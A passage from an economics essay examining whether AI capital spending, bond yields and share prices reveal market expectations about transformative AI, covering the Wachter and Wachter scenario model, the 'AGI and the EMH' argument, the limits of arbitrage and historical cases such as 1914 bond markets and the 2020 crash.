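The probability-weighted average addition is about 26%, but the capital spending supports only the first 5%. The rest comes from the two coin flips, which represent uncertainty about industry forecasts. Jessica Wachter, in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), explained that a coin flip is the best way to model the fact that nobody knows. That is a reasonable way to build scenarios, but the dates 2029 and 2030 are therefore assumptions, and the model is not evidence that companies expect transformative AI by then.

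Even the "singularity" scenario adds only about 8% a year on average between 2024 and 2030, far below the 30% threshold that Chow and colleagues use. Some executives expect more. Wachter and Wachter calculate that AI on the scale described by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would need about three further booms, while their most extreme scenario allows for only two.

They put the chance of another boom at 4% in each year after 2030. They derive this from the S&P 500's dividend yield of about 1%. If investors require a real return of 8%, dividends must grow by about 7% a year, and a 4% annual chance of a 2.7-fold boom gives an average growth rate close to that. This calculation leaves out share buybacks. If buybacks brought the total payout to 2.5% of share value a year, the required growth would be 5.5% and the chance of a boom about 3.3%.

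The simulated outcomes for 2050 vary widely. In the moderate scenario, AI adds an average of 30% to output by then, with a 10th to 90th percentile range of about 5% to 58%. The low end is also the most common outcome, because 44% of the simulated paths have no further boom after 2030. In the singularity scenario, the average is 231%, with a range of 58% to 440% between the same percentiles. The paper's figure of about 7% long-run annual growth is for the AI sector, and would apply to the whole economy only once AI made up nearly all of it.

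The model also helps to explain how companies could spend a trillion dollars a year on AI without much effect on bond yields. With risk aversion of 3, the safe real interest rate rises by 0.2 to 0.55 percentage points across the three scenarios. Faster growth would also make government debt safer, which could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the increase in US yields. The remaining increase is smaller than the uncertainty about the term premium, so flat yields would be weak evidence that the companies are wrong. The extra return on shares rises by less than one point. The paper's headline figure of three points applies only to the limiting case in which the AI sector has become the whole economy.

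#### Rivalry

The main objection is that companies may spend because they are afraid of one another. In a race where the winner takes most of the market, each company invests as if it might win, and together they build more than the market can use. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* points out that such overbuilding would make the implied productivity gain too high, while a shortage of computing power would make it too low.

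Wachter and Wachter reply by repeating the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. Amazon's productivity would still have to rise to 2.0 times its earlier level, Meta's to 2.5, Alphabet's to 3.1, Microsoft's to 3.6 and Oracle's to 6.1. So a company that spends this much must expect a large gain for itself, even if it ignores its rivals.

That rebuts the claim that the spending means nothing, but a gain for one company need not be a gain for the sector. If five equal companies each triple their capital and only one survives, the sector is left with three-fifths of the capital it started with, unless someone buys and runs the failed companies' data centres. Wachter and Wachter accept that output would grow less if some of the companies failed.

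Defensive spending is harder to account for in the model. Suppose a company expects to lose $50 billion of yearly profit to a rival unless it spends $100 billion on AI. At the model's 15% return and 25% depreciation, the investment has to bring in $40 billion a year, so it is worth making even if it only preserves existing profits. The calculation would wrongly imply that the company expects higher productivity.

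But rivalry doesn't force every rich technology company to spend. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) notes that Apple has been relatively cautious and has not increased its capital spending on a comparable scale. Apple is only a partial counterexample, because it doesn't depend on renting out computing power the way Amazon and Microsoft do.

The calculation also assumes that managers invest sensibly. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that this assumption is made in advance, and that the argument would have a problem if companies were investing without thinking about the future.

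#### How far ahead the spending looks

Capital spending mainly reflects the AI revenue that companies expect over the next few years, because most of the money goes on equipment that loses value quickly. At 25% depreciation a year, the equipment is worth about a third of its price after four years, so companies that buy chips in 2026 need most of the revenue by about 2030. A manager who expected nothing important from AI until 2040 would have little reason to buy chips now. Buildings and power supplies last longer, but they account for only about a third of the cost of a data centre.

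Investors could be disappointed even if such a forecast is correct. In the moderate scenario, AI earns enough to justify the spending, but Jessica Wachter predicts in The Capitol Forum's transcript that there will be widespread pessimism and a massive slowdown in investment if everyone concludes that no further booms are coming. Chip shares would probably fall sharply, even though the companies that bought the chips had been right to do so.

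#### Counting the same evidence twice

The five companies' spending is a large part of Nvidia's revenue, so their capital budgets and Nvidia's share price are not independent signs of confidence in AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds a similar circularity in forecasts, because the biggest spenders often make the boldest predictions about AI. Wachter and Wachter's scenarios use capital spending for the first boom, industry forecasts for the next two, and share prices for the years after 2030. Anyone who cites their results alongside high share prices and executives' predictions is therefore counting some of the same evidence twice.

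### A checklist for "the market expects AI by year X"

1. **What counts as AI here?** An extra 5% of output by 2030 and growth of 30% a year are very different forecasts.
2. **Where does the year come from?** Look for a price tied to dates on both sides of year X. If there isn't one, someone has probably assumed the year.
3. **What would the price be without AI?** Ask who estimated that, and how much the answer changes under another reasonable estimate.
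4. **Who is supposed to gain?** The same bond yield can imply a high or low probability of AI depending on whether the people who buy bonds expect to be richer or poorer.
5. **What else fits the pattern?** Check the other scenarios, then deficits, inflation and ordinary changes in interest rates.
6. **Is each piece of evidence new?** Count prices that usually move together as one signal, or adjust for the correlation.
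7. **What would have counted against the claim?** If rising and falling yields would both have supported it, yields are not evidence for it.

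## Deciding how far to trust the market

In their January 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH* (artificial general intelligence and the efficient-market hypothesis), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that either investors are right and transformative AI is probably decades away, or they are badly wrong and anyone who knows better can profit. They calculated that the 30-year real yield would be 5.9% under Ajeya Cotra's forecast and 2.8% if AI had no prospect of transforming anything. The actual yield was 1.6%. An even chance of arrival by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points, and the same chance by 2032 would have added 6.5. They concluded that investors were decisively rejecting arrival within ten years.

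The choice leaves out a third possibility, that investors had short timelines and priced bonds correctly because the prospect of AI lowers yields, as in the Maresca model that Marginal Revolution quoted. If Chow and colleagues are right that the prospect of AI raises yields, the question is whether people who knew better could have corrected the price.

### Who could correct a mistaken price

Savers could push up yields by spending more and lending less. One reader of *AGI and the EMH* considered a person with $5 million to spend over 50 years, at $100,000 a year, who learns that there is a 50% chance the world will end in five years. At an interest rate of zero, the best plan is to spend $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that. If everybody did this, yields would have to rise a lot. But the change raises the person's expected utility only from 82.5 to 82.9 on the reader's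 scale, and a small cost of borrowing would wipe out the gain, so many savers who believed the forecast might reasonably leave their spending unchanged.

That leaves traders, who would have to know about AI, know which way yields will move, control enough money, be able to wait until others agree with them, and collect their profits while money is still useful. The potential profit is large. Investors held about $17 trillion of Treasuries in early 2023, and Chow and colleagues estimated that a three-percentage-point rise in yields on bonds maturing in more than ten years would be worth about $1 trillion to people who had bet on it.

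Few bond traders were probably thinking about AI at the time. A commenter who traded interest rates for a large hedge fund said that nobody in that market talked about AI causing a huge rise in growth, and that rates rarely reflect events more than a year or two away. Another commenter wrote that Jane Street, a trading firm where many people read about AI risk, does not make multi-year bets on interest rates. Chow and colleagues replied that the fund manager Cathie Wood expected artificial general intelligence within 6 to 12 years, and that Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the prospect of superintelligence by 2047. These examples show that the idea was public, but Wood and Son were buying technology companies, which does not correct bond prices.

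### Shorting a long bond

To short a bond, a trader borrows it, sells it and hopes to buy it back at a lower price. Chow and colleagues suggested doing this with LTPZ, a fund that holds long inflation-protected Treasuries. Its price falls by about 18% if real yields rise by one percentage point and by about 45% if they rise by three. The reader who checked in early 2023 found that borrowing the fund's shares cost between 4% and 6.44% a year. The trader also owes the lender the income on the bonds but earns interest on the money from the sale. The table shows the profit on a $100 position, assuming that these two amounts cancel.

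| Yields rise after | One point, 4% fee | One point, 6.44% fee | Three points, 4% fee | Three points, 6.44% fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $14 | $12 | $41 | $39 |
| 3 years | $6 | −$1 | $33 | $26 |
| 5 years | −$2 | −$14 | $25 | $13 |
| 8 years | −$14 | −$33 | $13 | −$6 |

A trader can therefore be right about yields and still lose money by being a few years early. If other investors are equally likely to change their minds in any year, the trade breaks even when the chance that they do so in a given year equals the yearly fee divided by the gain. With a 5% fee, that chance must be 11% if yields would then rise by three percentage points, or 28% if they would rise by one.

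A large fund that borrowed the bonds directly would usually pay much less, so its main problem would be risk. If yields typically move by 6 basis points a day, the position gains or loses about 19% in an average year. An 11% chance of making $45 is worth only $5 a year, which is roughly what shares have offered for similar risk. If yields first fell by a percentage point, the trader would be down $22 and would have to find more collateral.

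Betting on a particular distant year is harder still. The same reader spent nearly two months trying to short a December 2032 futures contract on dollar interest rates, gradually lowering the asking price. The reader then gave up for lack of buyers and settled for the September 2029 contract.

The 30-year real yield rose by about 1.35 points between the end of 2022 and late September 2026. A $100 short position would have earned roughly $24 from that rise, before fees of $15 to $24 at the rates above. Nvidia's shares had meanwhile risen by about 1,000% by September 2025, as Halperin recalled in the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*. Someone with short timelines and limited money had good reason to buy shares in chip makers rather than bet against bonds.

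### Limits to arbitrage

Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, point out that almost all real arbitrage, unlike the textbook kind, needs capital and is risky, and that a small number of specialists do it with other people's money. Suppose a fund shorts bonds at a real yield of 1.6% and the yield drops to 0.6%. If the manager was right that yields were too low, the trade is now even better. But the clients see a 22% loss, and some of them withdraw their money. The manager then has to buy bonds back, which pushes yields further down. Arbitrage can therefore fail just when a price is furthest from where it should be.

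A long wait can keep a price wrong even when correcting it carries no risk. Halperin's example is election betting, where contracts on people with no real chance of becoming president trade at prices that are too high four years before the election. Suppose one of these contracts costs 3 cents. Anyone who bets against it ties up 97 cents for four years to earn 3 cents, which is less than 0.8% a year. Traders can earn more from Treasury bills, so they don't correct the price.

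### Bets that pay too late

A bet that pays out when transformative AI arrives is worse, because the money may come when nobody can use it. A buyer who understands this won't buy the contract even years ahead, unless they hope to resell it to someone who doesn't.

A commenter on *AGI and the EMH* applied this to bond traders who fear extinction. These traders die before they can collect if they are right, and lose money and perhaps their jobs if they are wrong. Traders who bet early on a pandemic or a bankruptcy profit once everyone agrees that it has happened, but that point never comes with extinction. On this view, bond prices carry no information about whether AI will kill everyone in 2030. At most, they show whether traders expect many people to believe it a couple of years from now.

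Chow and colleagues answered that this objection would rule out every bet that a price is wrong, because anyone making such a bet has to wait for other people to agree. Someone who shorts bonds in 2026 needs yields to rise by about 2029, whether or not AI ever arrives. One defender of the essay found it odd to imagine artists storming parliament and accountants out of work without bond traders noticing.

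The reply is good if AI's effects become obvious several years before it transforms the economy. If the warning lasts only a few months, even a trader who is certain of arrival in 2036 has little reason to short bonds before 2035, and today's yields could be the same as in a world without AI. Chow and colleagues accept that the trade would fail if a sudden takeoff were combined with very inefficient markets. They suggest borrowing instead, which doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year expects to repay only half of a one-year loan, and should want to borrow at any rate below 100%. But few people can borrow much at the Treasury's rate, so their borrowing would hardly move yields.

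The hedge-fund trader also objected that the Federal Reserve would cut rates and buy bonds if yields rose years before the growth that would justify them. It could probably do this for a while, but if households were spending more because they expected to be rich, this would cause inflation and the Federal Reserve would have to stop.

A low long-term yield is therefore fairly good evidence that few traders expect a general change of mind soon, but much weaker evidence about what AI will do in fifteen years.

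### Lithium in 1954

Chow and colleagues oversimplify the story of how Armen Alchian used share prices to identify lithium in the hydrogen bomb. *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) examines the daily prices. Shares in Lithium Corporation of America gained 461%, but over the whole of 1954 and mostly after the test on 1 March. Shares in the three other metal producers Newhard used for comparison rose by 61% to 64% rather than staying flat, and the Dow Jones index rose by 43%.

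The company's shares cost $5.13 at the end of 1953, $8.88 on the last trading day before the test and $13.13 three weeks after it. These prices don't match Alchian's memory that the shares rose from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, before he wrote his memo and before the test. He probably did the study after the test, as Newhard reconstructs it.

Lithium's role in the hydrogen bomb was also less secret than the story suggests. *Popular Science* had speculated about it in 1952, and on 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* called lithium the key to a new hydrogen bomb that was simpler and cheaper than earlier ones. Demand from makers of grease and ceramics was growing too, and the company's profit in the first half of 1954 was nearly double what it had been a year earlier.

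Even so, the shares clearly stood out, and Newhard thinks private information was spreading. The price took weeks to respond, barely moving in the first few days after the test. The market also had unusually good conditions for finding the answer, none of which hold for the date of transformative AI. Some people already knew the answer, the company did little besides lithium, and military orders could follow within a year or two.

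### Bonds in 1914

Share and bond markets did much worse before the First World War. Ferguson (2008), in *Earning from History?*, gives weekly bond yields for the summer of 1914. British government bonds yielded 3.33% two days before the Austrian archduke Franz Ferdinand died on 28 June, and they still yielded 3.33% on 24 July, the day after Austria's ultimatum to Serbia. A week later they yielded 3.55%, so their price had fallen by about 6%. Ferguson found no mention of possible financial consequences in the English-language press before 22 July.

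He concludes that the war took investors completely by surprise. British yields are weaker evidence for this than they look. British bonds had lost 9.3% by the end of the year, so a ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of war should have lowered their price by only about 0.9% and raised the yield by 0.03 percentage points. Yields changed by more than that in an ordinary week in June. Anyone looking for a warning would have done better to watch Austria, the most exposed borrower, than Britain, the safest. Austrian bonds had more to lose, and their yield rose from 4.65% to 4.94% in the week to 17 July, before the ultimatum.

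That was still only two weeks' notice of a war whose causes historians trace back decades. The crises over Morocco and the Balkans in the previous ten years had hardly affected London bond prices. Ferguson also suggests that investors learn mainly from recent wars and stop paying attention after about 25 years. Investors did prepare in the late 1930s, because they remembered 1914, but today's investors have no earlier arrival of transformative AI to learn from.

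A trader who foresaw the war would also have had trouble collecting their profits. Vienna's exchange closed on 27 July, the other continental exchanges had shut by 30 July, and London and New York followed the next day. London did not reopen until January.

### Shares in early 2020

American shares began to crash on 20 February 2020 and lost about a third of their value in just over a month. Commenters on the essay by Chow and colleagues disagree about whether the market reacted late to the coronavirus. One had read a warning on a forum on 26 January and by 6 February was discussing which supplies to buy. Some people made large profits by buying options that paid off if shares fell. Others answered that 21 February was the first day that at least three countries outside China reported ten or more new cases, and that the crash came about three weeks before most of the public took the virus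 seriously. Only one participant in a forecasting tournament in mid-January thought it more likely than not that the virus would kill 10,000 people.

These are recollections, and people who sold early are more likely to share theirs. Both sides put the delay at a few weeks at most, but the event was only weeks away and anyone could follow it in daily case counts, so the episode is weak evidence about a forecast for 2035. It does show how hard it is to turn a correct forecast into a correct trade, because shares soon recovered and high inflation followed. The bond trade on AI requires predicting long-term real yields, and one commenter argued that someone who knew in January that a pandemic was coming would have struggled to do that, though they could have guessed that share prices would become more volatile.

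### The 2023 reading, four years on

World output is growing by far less than 30% a year, so transformative AI as Chow and colleagues define it has not arrived. This is weak evidence in the market's favour. The table shows how likely it was not to have arrived by now on three timelines from January 2023, if the chance of arrival was the same every year.

| Timeline | Chance of no arrival by the end of 2026 |
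|---|---|
| 50% within five years | 57% |
| 50% within ten years | 76% |
| Cotra's, at 2% a year | 92% |

Someone who was undecided between the first timeline and no arrival for decades should now favour the latter by about 1.7 to 1. Four uneventful years are hardly any evidence against Cotra's timeline.

What people have learned about AI since January 2023 counts against the market. In the forecasts Chow and colleagues listed that November, Cotra's median was 2040, the researcher Tom Davidson's was 2043, and two surveys of machine-learning researchers gave dates around 2060. Metaculus forecasts moved earlier around most of the major model releases up to the end of 2025, and the biggest technology companies' capital spending has grown nearly fivefold since 2022. Halperin told the Mercatus Center in March that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. If investors had seen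 this coming in January 2023, Nvidia's shares could not have risen as much as they have. Even enormous surprises are compatible with efficient markets, but it is hard to believe that prices that month reflected the careful judgment of people who had studied AI.

The rise in real yields is weak evidence for or against trusting the market. Chow and colleagues said a correction would come if markets were wrong, but this rise may not be that correction. When Halperin spoke in March, the 30-year yield was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years, and he thought monetary policy was the probable reason. Yields also tended to fall around model releases, whereas a correction would have raised them. Even if AI explained the whole increase, the yield would still be only about half of the 5.9% that Cotra's forecast implied.

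More investors have a view on AI now than in 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose arguments with Halperin inspired the essay, runs a hedge fund that trades on short timelines. It reportedly had about $1.5 billion by September 2025, and Aschenbrenner has said he expects interest rates to rise once bond traders take AI seriously. Halperin thinks market prices were most useful before ChatGPT, when few people were studying the question. They are probably more useful now, since a price can only combine opinions that traders hold. A 30-year yield of about 3% in 2026 is better evidence of what investors believe than 1.6% was in 2022, although the fund's $1.5 billion is very little next to the Treasury market. Halperin also noted in September 2025 that banks and consultancies had, on average, barely changed their ten-year growth forecasts.

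The ten-year part of the reading can't be settled until 2032. If growth is still ordinary then, the low yields of 2022 will have been consistent with what happened, whether or not bond buyers had thought about AI. If transformative AI arrives before then, it will matter whether yields rose several years ahead, as Chow and colleagues would expect, or only in the last few months, too late to be a useful warning.
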